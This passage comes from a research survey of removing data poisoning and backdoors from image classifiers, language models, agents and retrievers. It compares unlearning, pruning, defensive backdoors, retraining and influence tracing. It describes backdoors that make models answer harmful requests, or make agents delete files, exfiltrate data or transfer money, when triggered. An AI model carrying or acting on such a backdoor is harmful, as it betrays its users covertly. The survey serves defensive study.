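I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

If the model has no trace of the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model learned from the noisy picture, its loss tends to fall in the direction of the noise, so I tends to be negative.

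Take a picture with only two pixels, where ε = 0.1, the noise was (−0.05, −0.10) and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Then

I = (3 × −0.05 + 4 × −0.10) / (0.1 × 5) = −1.1

A single value of −1.1 is weak evidence, because unrelated noise would give a value at least that far from zero about 27% of the time. An average over many images gives much stronger evidence. In one experiment with 750 noisy images, the average was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after unlearning with noisy descent. For unrelated noise, the average of 750 values would have a standard error of 1/√750, or 0.037, so the average after unlearning is still more than six standard errors from zero.

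The next table shows the share of the noise patterns that the test detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a model that had unlearned the patterns perfectly, the share would be 1%.

| Method (image model, 750 noisy images) | Patterns recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | |
| Continued descent | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Continuing the last layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Retraining the last layers | 2.6% | 88.8% |
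| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy descent | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining without the noisy images | 1.0% | 89.9% |

Noisy descent came closest, but it did not work as well on text. When 2.5% of the reviews contained noise, noisy descent lowered GPT-2's recognition rate from 14.3% to 11.0%, close to the 10% that perfect unlearning would give, but accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model. Selective Synaptic Dampening failed on the image model at every setting the researchers tried.

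The test takes about a minute and needs only one trained model, while the more careful membership tests need hundreds. However, the developer has to add the noise before training, so the test can show whether an unlearning method works in general but not whether it has removed a particular attack. The test also detects whether the deleted examples still influence the model, not whether that influence is harmful. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models can differ detectably from retrained ones even when all the data is clean, because they more often recognise slightly altered copies of the deleted examples. A model that fails the noise test may therefore be safe to use, though this does not excuse the failures on "Disney" and the chosen pictures.

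### Why the methods fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small budget allows. They tested this on a simple classifier by training it with and without 384 poisoned images, and with and without 384 random clean ones. Removing the poisoned images shifted the weights much more than removing the clean ones.

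The other explanation is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data doesn't affect. In an artificial problem with 10,000 examples, the updates from clean data were almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the poison. The same difficulty limits clean training, and it suggests that an effective method must learn from the poisoned examples.

Both experiments used very simple models, and the second used the attack that lowers accuracy on everything. Continued descent, which trains only on clean data, worked fairly well against that attack in ResNet-18. The explanation may still be right for narrower attacks, but the experiment doesn't show that it is.

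It also leaves open why gradient ascent, which does use the poisoned examples, did so badly. One reason is that ascent trains the model away from the wrong answer without training it towards the right one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show the consequence in a classifier. Suppose a trigger makes a model label a world-news story as sport, with probabilities of 0.90 for sport, 0.06 for business and 0.04 for world news. One step of ascent lowers the score for sport in proportion to 1 − 0.90 and raises each other score in proportion to its probability. Business gains more than world news, so the trigger may produce a different wrong answer. The attack success rate would then still fall to zero, because it counts only the answer the attacker wanted.

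### When some of the poison is missing

If an audit misses some of the poison, a model retrained without the examples it found can still be poisoned, so unlearning that perfectly imitates retraining can fail too. In the tests mentioned earlier, Goel and colleagues added a mark to one corner of 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and changed those images' labels, which made the mark a backdoor trigger. After they removed 400 of the 500, a retrained model still learned the backdoor from the remaining 100.

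Retraining had a different effect on the swapped cats and dogs, helping steadily more as the developer found more of them. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to how much the bad examples have in common. A model can learn a shared trigger from a few examples and apply it to any picture. Labels changed at random have no shared pattern, so a wrong label left in the data does little harm beyond that one picture. The swapped classes fall between these extremes.

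Goel and colleagues found one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, that removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 50 of the 500 marked images (10%). It doesn't train on the retained data, so the 450 marked images left there could not restore the backdoor. The backdoor also depended heavily on a few weights. Some were about 800 times as important to the known poison as to the rest of the data, and shrinking them disabled the trigger for every image.

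The same method had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. No weight there had a ratio above 200, which suggests that the confusion was spread through the network and mixed with what the model needs to recognise animals. The failure in the noise test fits this explanation too, since every noise pattern was different and there was no common trigger for a few weights to store. Even where the method succeeded, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 8.9 points from 90.5%.

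*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states as a general rule that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data. That fits retraining against this backdoor well, but the rule has exceptions. On medical scans with only two possible labels, SCRUB also did well even when much of the poison had not been found, because moving the model away from the wrong label moves it towards the correct one.

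All these results assume that the known examples are a random sample of the poison and include no clean examples by mistake. A real audit might find every poisoned page from one website and none from another. If the two sites carried different triggers, the known examples would provide no information about the second site's trigger.

### Methods that report success

REM, the method proposed by Schoepf and colleagues, is designed to direct poison, including poison nobody has found, into neurons that it later deletes. It first adds new neurons to the network. It then uses the known poisoned examples to remove the poison from the original network, which also damages the model's useful abilities. REM repairs those abilities by training on the whole training set, which reintroduces the unknown poison. During this training, all the known poisoned examples pass through the same group of new neurons,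 while every other example passes through its own random selection. The shared group becomes the easiest place for the network to store the poison, including poison from the unidentified examples. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

The researchers tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. They tried three kinds of corruption and varied the share of corrupted images that were known from 10% to 100%. On average, the repaired model gave the right label to 81.2% of the corrupted images, compared with 53.6% after retraining and 35.3% with no repair. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.5%, the same as after retraining. These are strong results, but the models were small image classifiers and the only trigger tested was simple. REM also needs the complete training set.

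Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, worked with CLIP and assumed that the defender knows the trigger. Their method first makes the backdoor stronger, by training the poisoned model θ_b on about 1,500 examples with the trigger and the attacker's answer. If this produces weights θ_s, the difference between the two shows roughly which changes serve the backdoor, and the defender subtracts it:

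θ_repaired = θ_b − a(θ_s − θ_b)

The defender chooses the strength a by checking the results on a small set of examples. On the larger of two CLIP models, each of four backdoors worked more than 99% of the time before unlearning and at most 0.2% of the time afterwards. Accuracy fell by about one to two points. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced accuracy more in most cases and left the most persistent backdoor working at least 73% of the time.

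Gradient ascent did nearly as well in this experiment, which seems to contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models keep a backdoor more separate from their useful abilities, so removing the backdoor does less harm to those abilities. The attacks also differed, because an image attack aimed at one chosen picture has no trigger to unlearn. Ascent was still fragile, since one or two passes through the examples were enough and further passes often made accuracy drop sharply.

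For language models, *RapidUn* (2025) assumes that the defender has the known poisoned prompts and a correct answer to each. Having these answers avoids the main weakness of gradient ascent, but someone has to supply them.

Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning, from November 2026, assumes less. Chapagain and colleagues use an automatic detector to find suspicious training examples, then estimate the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common among them. They insert the estimated trigger into clean texts and train the model to treat both versions alike. For a clean text x with label y and its triggered version x′, the software minimises the sum of:

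- the ordinary loss on x and y
- the difference between the predictions for x and x′
- 0.1 times the difference between the model's internal representations of x and x′
- 0.05 times the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones

The second term penalizes any change in the prediction, including a change from one wrong answer to another. If the divergence between the two predictions is at most d, a standard inequality limits the change in the probability of any answer to √(d/2). With d = 0.02, for example, no answer's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. This limit holds only for texts and triggers on which the divergence is that small, and the researchers say that it does not guarantee deletion.

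They tested the method on five language models with 66 million to about 7 billion weights, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. For each of the 45 combinations, they compared accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model trained only on clean data. Their method came closer to the clean model's accuracy than the best competitor did in 30 cases. With one model and a trigger made of a rare sentence structure, the gap from the clean model was 0.4 points for their method and 12.1 for the competitor. With another model and the same kind of trigger, their method's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the clean model, and the competitor did about as badly.

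The researchers did not measure how accurately the detector found the poison, so it is unclear whether such failures come from the detector or the repair. The poison was also plentiful, at 10% of the examples outside the attacker's chosen class. The repair made ten passes through the clean data, while the original fine-tuning took five, so a developer who still had a clean starting model could have fine-tuned it again with less compute. The method would be more useful if the poison had entered during pretraining, but nobody has tested it in that setting.

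| Work | What the defender needs | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, testing Selective Synaptic Dampening | A random 10% of the poison, and the training data | A simple image backdoor |
| Schoepf and colleagues | At least 10% of the bad examples, and the whole training set | Small image classifiers, with three kinds of corruption |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | The trigger, the attacker's answer and about 1,500 triggered examples | Four backdoors in CLIP |
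| Chapagain and colleagues | Training data to search, a trigger that software can estimate, and clean examples | Most of 45 tests on text classification |

All the successes depend on the poison having a recognisable pattern, and three of the four rows concern images. None of these experiments removed a backdoor that a language model had learned in pretraining and that affected free-form answers or an agent's commands. A developer who has found the poison behind such a backdoor has little evidence that unlearning would work, and would have to compare it with retraining, perhaps after tracing other responsible examples.

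Developers also need to check who is asking for data to be removed. Deletion requests can be abused to make a model less safe, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*.

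## Repair when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a model usually has neither the poisoned examples nor the trigger, so they cannot use most unlearning methods. Pruning needs neither, because it deletes parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use, where a backdoor might be. It worked well on small classifiers but has done little for language models. Defenders can also install a known backdoor, called a defensive backdoor, and then train it away in the hope that the unknown one disappears with it. This has removed many unknown backdoors from language models, with important exceptions.

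### Pruning idle neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) considers a customer who pays another company to train a neural network and receives one with a backdoor. The researchers built three such networks. A face recogniser named the wrong person when someone wore a particular pair of sunglasses, a speech recogniser misidentified digits when a certain noise was present, and a traffic-sign reader misclassified signs that had a sticky note on them.

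A neuron in these networks computes

output = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input from the previous layer, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. If w·x + b is negative, the output is zero and the neuron is idle. Liu and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons that are idle on clean inputs. Their repair has four steps:

1. Run clean examples through the network and record the average output of each neuron in one late layer.
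2. Delete the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Train the remaining network briefly on clean data.

The first deletions changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those neurons. The next deletions removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate fell sharply. By then, the deletions had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, but accuracy on clean inputs had barely changed. A real defender can't see the attack success rate, so they can only use a drop in clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

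The table shows the attack success rate after each repair. For pruning alone, the researchers accepted a loss of about four points of accuracy.

| Network | No repair | Clean training alone | Pruning alone | Pruning, then clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

Clean training left two of the backdoors working because it doesn't change the weights of idle neurons. Deleting those neurons first solves this problem, and clean training then restores the accuracy lost by deleting them. After both steps, accuracy was at most 0.2 points below its original level. The clean training took minutes, while training a large image network from scratch could take days.

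An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also activate. Against this attack, pruning alone reduced the face recogniser's accuracy to below 23% before the backdoor weakened. Because clean inputs activate those neurons, training on clean data can change them. Combining pruning with this training reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces and digits and to 37% for traffic signs.

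### Pruning language models

Liu and colleagues tested only one type of network and warned that the method might not work on others. Their networks had narrow tasks and far more neurons than they needed, so a modest set of clean examples could show which neurons were dispensable. A language model has a much wider range of uses, so a small set of clean prompts would probably leave many useful neurons inactive, and pruning would delete those too.

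A backdoor in a language model may also use the same components as normal abilities. Bouger and colleagues cite research on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers deliberately added language-switching backdoors during pretraining. The attention heads (components that pass information between words) that responded to the trigger were largely the ones that normally determine the output language. Deleting them to disable the backdoor might therefore also damage the model's ability to write French. In other research they cite, deleting about 3% of a model's heads suppressed a backdoor, but the researchers first had to find the right ones, which would be hard without knowing the trigger.

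Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) report the main recent test of pruning on a language model in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Three versions of this backdoor worked on 78% to 93% of prompts without repair and on 71% to 92% after pruning.

This was a weak test of the full method from 2018. The researchers had added the backdoor through an adapter, and they pruned only the adapter, deleting half of its weights, or about 0.15% of the whole model. They chose the smallest weights rather than the idle neurons, and did no clean training afterwards. The result does show that a light, general-purpose pruning method doesn't remove these backdoors.

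Microsoft's researchers hid the Lazarus backdoor in fewer than ten rarely active neurons, so it resembles the backdoors in the early classifiers. Pruning might therefore work better against a backdoor like Lazarus, but this is only an inference from its design.

### Installing a backdoor in order to remove it

The defensive-backdoor method begins with a model that may contain an attacker's backdoor. The defender chooses a new trigger and trains the model to misbehave when that trigger appears. Next, the defender trains the model on examples that contain the new trigger but show normal behaviour. If the two backdoors depend on the same parts of the network, this training should weaken both.

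Iwahana and colleagues checked whether different backdoors do affect a model in similar ways. If h(x) is the activity of one layer on prompt x, and x + t is the same prompt with trigger t, they computed

shift(t) = average over prompts of [h(x + t) − h(x)]

They then compared the shifts caused by two triggers, using a scale on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. All of these backdoors were designed to make the model answer harmful requests.

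The repair used only 200 examples to install the defensive backdoor and 200 to remove it. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger still worked on Llama. "Training on refusals" means ordinary clean training on harmful requests and refusals, without a defensive backdoor.

| Attacker's trigger | No repair | Training on refusals | Defensive backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
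| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The method gave similar results on two other models with 7 billion weights, and it also worked on models with 14 billion and 32 billion. When a model contained three unknown backdoors, one defensive backdoor reduced the success rate of each to about 4% or less. General helpfulness scores usually stayed about the same, though one model's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Each result comes from a single training run and 99 test prompts.

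The main drawback is that the defender must know what the attacker's backdoor is for. In one test, the defensive backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult, and removing it barely affected an attacker's backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest installing several defensive backdoors with different aims, but they didn't test this and expect it to need more computing. In their main experiment, they also had to train the model to give harmful answers before training it to stop, so a defender who abandoned the repair halfway would have a more dangerous model than before.

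### How far the effect spreads

Bouger and colleagues tested a wider range of aims. They used six models with roughly 1 billion to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, in four classes:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing a fixed sentence that gives the model's name as Bob or Alice
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

The researchers installed most of the backdoors by continuing pretraining for 50 steps. They then trained separate copies of each model, each to ignore a different trigger, and measured the effect on the other seven backdoors.

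Each removal took 20 training steps of 1,024 texts each. In 1% of these texts, only about 205 in total, the trigger appeared but the text continued normally. A control model received the same training without any trigger, and its backdoors remained as strong as before, so the effect came from training the model to ignore a trigger rather than from the additional clean text.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. In every model, however, the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after a backdoor from another class was removed, and even removing the Bob backdoor did not reliably remove the Alice one. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more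 robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

To study why some removals spread, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and processing block when a given trigger was present. This gives each removal a profile, a list with one number per component. The distance between removals i and j is

distance = Σ |profile_i − profile_j|

added up over the components. Suppose a model has two components. If removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.30 and 0.10, and removing the lower-case backdoor changes them by 0.25 and 0.12, the distance is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If removing the Bob backdoor changes them by 0.05 and 0.02, its distance from the French removal is 0.33.

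Removals usually suppressed the other backdoor when the distance was small but not when it was large. The rank correlation between distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.70 and 0.95 in the six models, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation doesn't prove that similar changes cause the effect to spread, since any successful repair would alter the model's activity on triggered prompts. A defender also can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires prompts containing its trigger.

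Two features of the experiment may have made the method look better than it is. All the main triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one. In four of the six models, the researchers also added the backdoors in the same training run, whereas a defender would add a backdoor to a model that an attacker had already poisoned.

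The two Gaperon models are closer to the real situation because their developers had added the French and German backdoors during pretraining, before Bouger and colleagues installed the other six. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, one of those six, weakened both the French and German ones. This is the best evidence so far that a defensive backdoor can affect one learned in pretraining.

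The removals themselves hardly changed benchmark scores, but installing the backdoors lowered them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger Qwen3 model fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during the 50 installation steps. The researchers attribute the loss to the extra pretraining, not to the backdoors. A defender would have to do similar training, so this loss is a drawback of the repair.

Their design also suggests an indirect check. A developer could install two known backdoors, train away only one, and test whether the other still works. If it does, there is little reason to think the unknown backdoor is gone. If both disappear, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attacker's backdoor may be of a different kind.

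### Tests on an agent that uses tools

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the method on backdoors that cause actions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to act as an office or banking assistant in a simulated environment. A trigger, such as a location, a network address or the language of the request, made the agent delete files, send data to an outsider or transfer money. They then installed a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and action.

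They ran 115 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the attacker's backdoor before the researchers began to remove the defensive one.

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Agent recognised the trigger but no longer took the attacker's action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |
| Defensive backdoor did not install | 15 |

According to the paper's summary, the method erased about 56% of the backdoors "across 115 experiments", but this percentage excludes the 15 failed installations. Including them would lower it to 49%. Excluding the failures is reasonable, because a defender knows the defensive trigger and would notice that it didn't work. Judged only by whether the attacker's action still occurs, the first step largely succeeded in 75 of the other 100 cases, because the action had also almost stopped in the 19 cases where the agent still recognised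 the trigger.

Huang and colleagues call those 19 cases rerouted, because the attacker's trigger could now set off the defender's action. The trigger did so at least half the time in only eight of them. The experiments used damaging actions for both backdoors, but a real defender should choose a harmless action, so that rerouting does no damage if the removal step fails.

The researchers then trained some of the agents to behave normally when the defensive trigger appeared. In one version, the agent carried out the user's task, and the success rate of the attacker's backdoor ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent acknowledged the trigger and refused the bad action, and the rate ended up below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These figures probably overstate how well the removal step works, because the selected runs included relatively few backdoors that had fully survived the first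 step. The results also lack a control with only ordinary fine-tuning, like the one Bouger and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much of the initial erasure came from the defensive backdoor.

Backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had installed two, three or four together. In those cases, installing a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). After the researchers removed the defensive backdoor, the original backdoors still worked less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers assumed the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and trained the agent to ignore it. This training also erased 52 of the 60 other backdoors, but in one case a backdoor that transferred money still worked every time.

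The attacker's backdoor never fully survived the first step when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This may be partly an artefact of the training examples, which taught the agent to announce the type of trigger it had detected. Two language triggers therefore produced the same announcement, and the defender's training could attach a new action to it. An attacker would have no reason to include such announcements.

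Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the poisoned examples were written. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived and trained new versions on examples generated by a different language model. The new backdoors worked equally well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. A repair that removes a backdoor trained on one set of examples may therefore fail to remove one with the same trigger and action that was trained on different examples.

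A repaired agent can still contain traces of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues estimated which words each layer made more likely at the start of an answer. In the repaired agent they examined, the final layers favoured the normal answer even when the attacker's trigger was present, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most favoured in inner layers. The experiment doesn't show whether later training could revive the bad action.

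The procedure can also ruin a model if the settings are wrong. After two of seven test installations at the standard learning rate, the agent could complete at most 4% of its ordinary tasks. At a lower rate, the same two agents completed 62% and 77%. A defender would need to test performance on ordinary tasks after installation as well as after removal.

### A search model that kept its backdoor

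*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) found that every repair it tested failed on a backdoored retriever, the part of an AI search tool that selects documents for a question. The backdoor made the retriever choose poor documents when a common word appeared in the question, so the search tool gave worse answers.

The table shows how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, on one of two question sets. A successful repair would raise the score with the trigger to about the score without it. The researchers measured a separate baseline for the defensive-backdoor tests.

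| Repair | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| Clean training | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| Pruning 30% of the weights, then clean training | 54.2 | 25.5 |
| None (defensive-backdoor tests) | 57.0 | 28.1 |
| Defensive backdoor, first version | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| Defensive backdoor, second version | 56.0 | 26.0 |

The other set of questions gave the same pattern. A shortage of clean data probably doesn't explain it, since the researchers trained on 27,500 clean examples and tried between 5 and 30 passes through them.

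In the second version of the defensive backdoor, the defender's trigger made the retriever prefer one particular document. After installation, the retriever preferred that document in all 512 test cases, and after removal it did so in none. A defender who could test only the known trigger would have concluded that the repair had worked perfectly, although the attacker's backdoor was as strong as before.

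The test shows that removing a defensive backdoor is not evidence that any other backdoor is gone. It doesn't refute the results on chatbots and agents, though. Xu and colleagues adapted a method designed for image tasks and acknowledge that a version suited to retrievers might do better. A retriever also produces embeddings instead of text, so its backdoors may work differently.

### Using ordinary data instead of a trigger

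Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, install and remove something that isn't a backdoor at all. They train the suspect model on ordinary science questions and answers, then make it unlearn them, while also training it on a separate set of clean questions throughout. To unlearn the science questions, they push the model's internal representation of each one towards the opposite direction. If h₀ is the original representation and h the current one, the training minimises

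1 − cos(h, −h₀)

which is 2 at the start, when h = h₀, and 0 when h points the opposite way.

In three language models, the success rate of the original backdoors fell from 93–99% to about 1%. An earlier defensive-backdoor method left success rates of 13–27% in the same comparison. Using gradient ascent for the unlearning step was almost as effective, but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary stories.

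If this result holds up, defenders may not need to know the attacker's aim. But the published comparison doesn't include training on the clean questions alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from installing and removing the science questions. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for two of the three models, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning.

Rachapudi and colleagues' method removed the backdoors but left a watermark working. The watermark, which lets a model's owner prove ownership, works like a backdoor, with a secret trigger and a set response. They count its survival as a benefit, which it is for the owner, but it also suggests that a hidden response can survive the procedure. The paper doesn't establish why the watermark survived when the backdoors didn't.

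### Fixed commands learned in pretraining

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining that makes an agent produce one particular command, and it survived clean post-training. The command is fixed, like the sentences that resisted removal in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, so this backdoor may also resist a defensive backdoor. This is an inference, since none of the repair experiments above used a fixed command learned in pretraining.

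| Experiment | What the attacker's trigger produced | Where the model learned it | Effect of removing a known backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues, Llama and Qwen3 | A fixed sentence | Continued pretraining | Little, if the known backdoor was from another class |
| Bouger and colleagues, Gaperon | French or German text | Original pretraining | Removing one language also removed the other |
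| Iwahana and colleagues | A fixed insult | Fine-tuning | Success fell from at least 96% to at most 3% |
| Huang and colleagues | A fixed action | Fine-tuning | Usually below 5% |

The insult and action results show that a fixed output does not always protect a backdoor. However, Iwahana and colleagues' defensive backdoor produced the same insult as the attacker's. If a defender had to match an attacker's command in the same way, they would need to know the command, and could then block it. Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging because the two backdoors caused different actions, but the attacker's and defender's training examples had the same format. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, which does not resemble the examples a defender would use to install a backdoor in an agent.

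A direct test would take agents poisoned during pretraining, then install and remove several defensive backdoors, some with commands similar to the attacker's and some with unrelated ones. It would also need many attempts per prompt and a control that receives the same amount of ordinary training.

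## Retraining and the records that make it affordable

A developer who can't repair the existing weights, or can't tell whether a repair worked, can retrain the model from scratch without the poison. Exact retraining certainly removes the influence of every deleted example, but it costs about as much as the original run and leaves in any poison that nobody has found. Most ways to find more of the poison or to retrain less depend on records the developer kept before or during training.

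### Why retraining is the standard

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so one document's effect mixes into every later update and nobody can simply subtract it. The final weights are not enough to tell whether a method has removed that effect, because training on different data can give similar weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore judge an unlearning method by its procedure, which must produce the same distribution of models as training without the deleted examples. Retraining without those examples meets this standard by definition.

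Bourtoule and colleagues had privacy law in mind and set poisoning aside because a poisoned model needs a weaker guarantee. The attack has to stop, even if some trace of the data remains. But poisoning is harder in another way, because the developer has to find the harmful data without a privacy request that identifies it. Goel and colleagues' tests showed that retraining can fail if the developer misses some of the poison.

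| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A copy of the training data, the software and the settings | Retraining on the same data minus the poison |
| The source of each document | Deleting everything from a compromised source |
| The order of the data, and regular checkpoints | Restarting from a point before the poison |
| A list of which model learned from which documents | Retraining only some models in a group |

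The source record helps most when an audit is incomplete. If the audit finds 30 poisoned pages on one forum, the developer can delete the whole forum, including any poisoned pages the audit missed. The copy of the data matters because the files behind a list of links change or disappear.

### Estimating which examples caused an output

Suppose a model has misbehaved and the developer wants to know which documents were responsible. The direct test would be to remove one document, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes, then repeat this for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

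I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output under investigation, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain each weight. A high score means the model would probably have been less likely to produce q without z.

Suppose a model has two weights and ∇L(q) = (2, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 2). Ignoring H, A scores 4 and B scores 2. If H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, B's score remains 2, but A's falls to 2 × 2/10 = 0.4 because the other data constrain the first weight so strongly that removing A would hardly change it.

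The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one example, which is a problem when the data is poisoned. If 250 similar documents installed a backdoor, it might work just as well after any one of them is removed.

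Influence methods did badly in early tests on poisoned language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned backdoors into two models with 7 billion weights each and checked whether the training example each method ranked highest had the same trigger as the test prompt. Three influence methods were right 72% to 82% of the time when the data contained one trigger, but only 16% to 43% of the time when it contained five. Simply comparing the model's internal activity on the training example and the prompt was right at least 95% of the time.

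A year later, the same group built on that result in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Their method represents each example by the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and by the gradient that shows how this activity would have to change to produce the answer. It then ranks training examples by their similarity to the bad output. In fine-tuning sets with 5% poison, practically all of the ten top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with at most 24% for six earlier methods.

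Searching the training data for examples similar to a bad output works well when the poison resembles the output it causes. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that made agents run a command, so this search might miss it.

Tracing is also less reliable in pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, then looked at the ten training sentences scored as most influential. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connected, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned only one. False claims are probably more like facts than grammar, so a developer who deleted every high-scoring document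 would lose a lot of clean text and might still miss much of the poison.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores predict the effects of changing the training data. On a model with 1.38 billion weights, their method, also called STRIDE, did best, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. It took 9.9 hours on one chip, compared with an estimated 52 to 116 hours for the closest competing methods. STRIDE was more useful for finding planted text. In a test on a smaller model fine-tuned on data containing hidden copies of maths problems, an existing gradient method found 62% of the copies on its own and 74% when combined with STRIDE.

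The computation needed for tracing is falling, at least for fine-tuning data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips, using only the last four blocks of the network. They tested the method on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60% of the time in one model and 87% in the other. *LoRIF* (2026) reports reusable influence estimates for a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but describes such methods as still impractical at the scale of the largest models.

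At Reddy and colleagues' speed, processing the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take about 14 months on the same eight chips. A larger cluster could do it in days, but even if every poisoned document ranked in the top 0.1%, the developer would still have 9.7 million candidates to check.

All these methods start from an example of the bad behaviour. A developer who has seen a backdoor work already has a prompt containing the trigger, so a sensible first step is to search the training data for phrases from that prompt. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, a standard keyword search matched or beat the best influence method on two of the four grammatical patterns.

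### Training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, prepare for tracing during training. They give each dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary request and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the request and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. The training minimises

L = L_ordinary + βL_tagged

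where β sets the weight of the tagged version. Afterwards, a developer who puts the marker in front of a request gets an answer followed by a tag. The marker works much like a backdoor trigger, except that its purpose is useful.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion weights and five datasets, including medical questions, common misconceptions and facts about fictional authors. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, given only the finished answers, was correct about 98% of the time.

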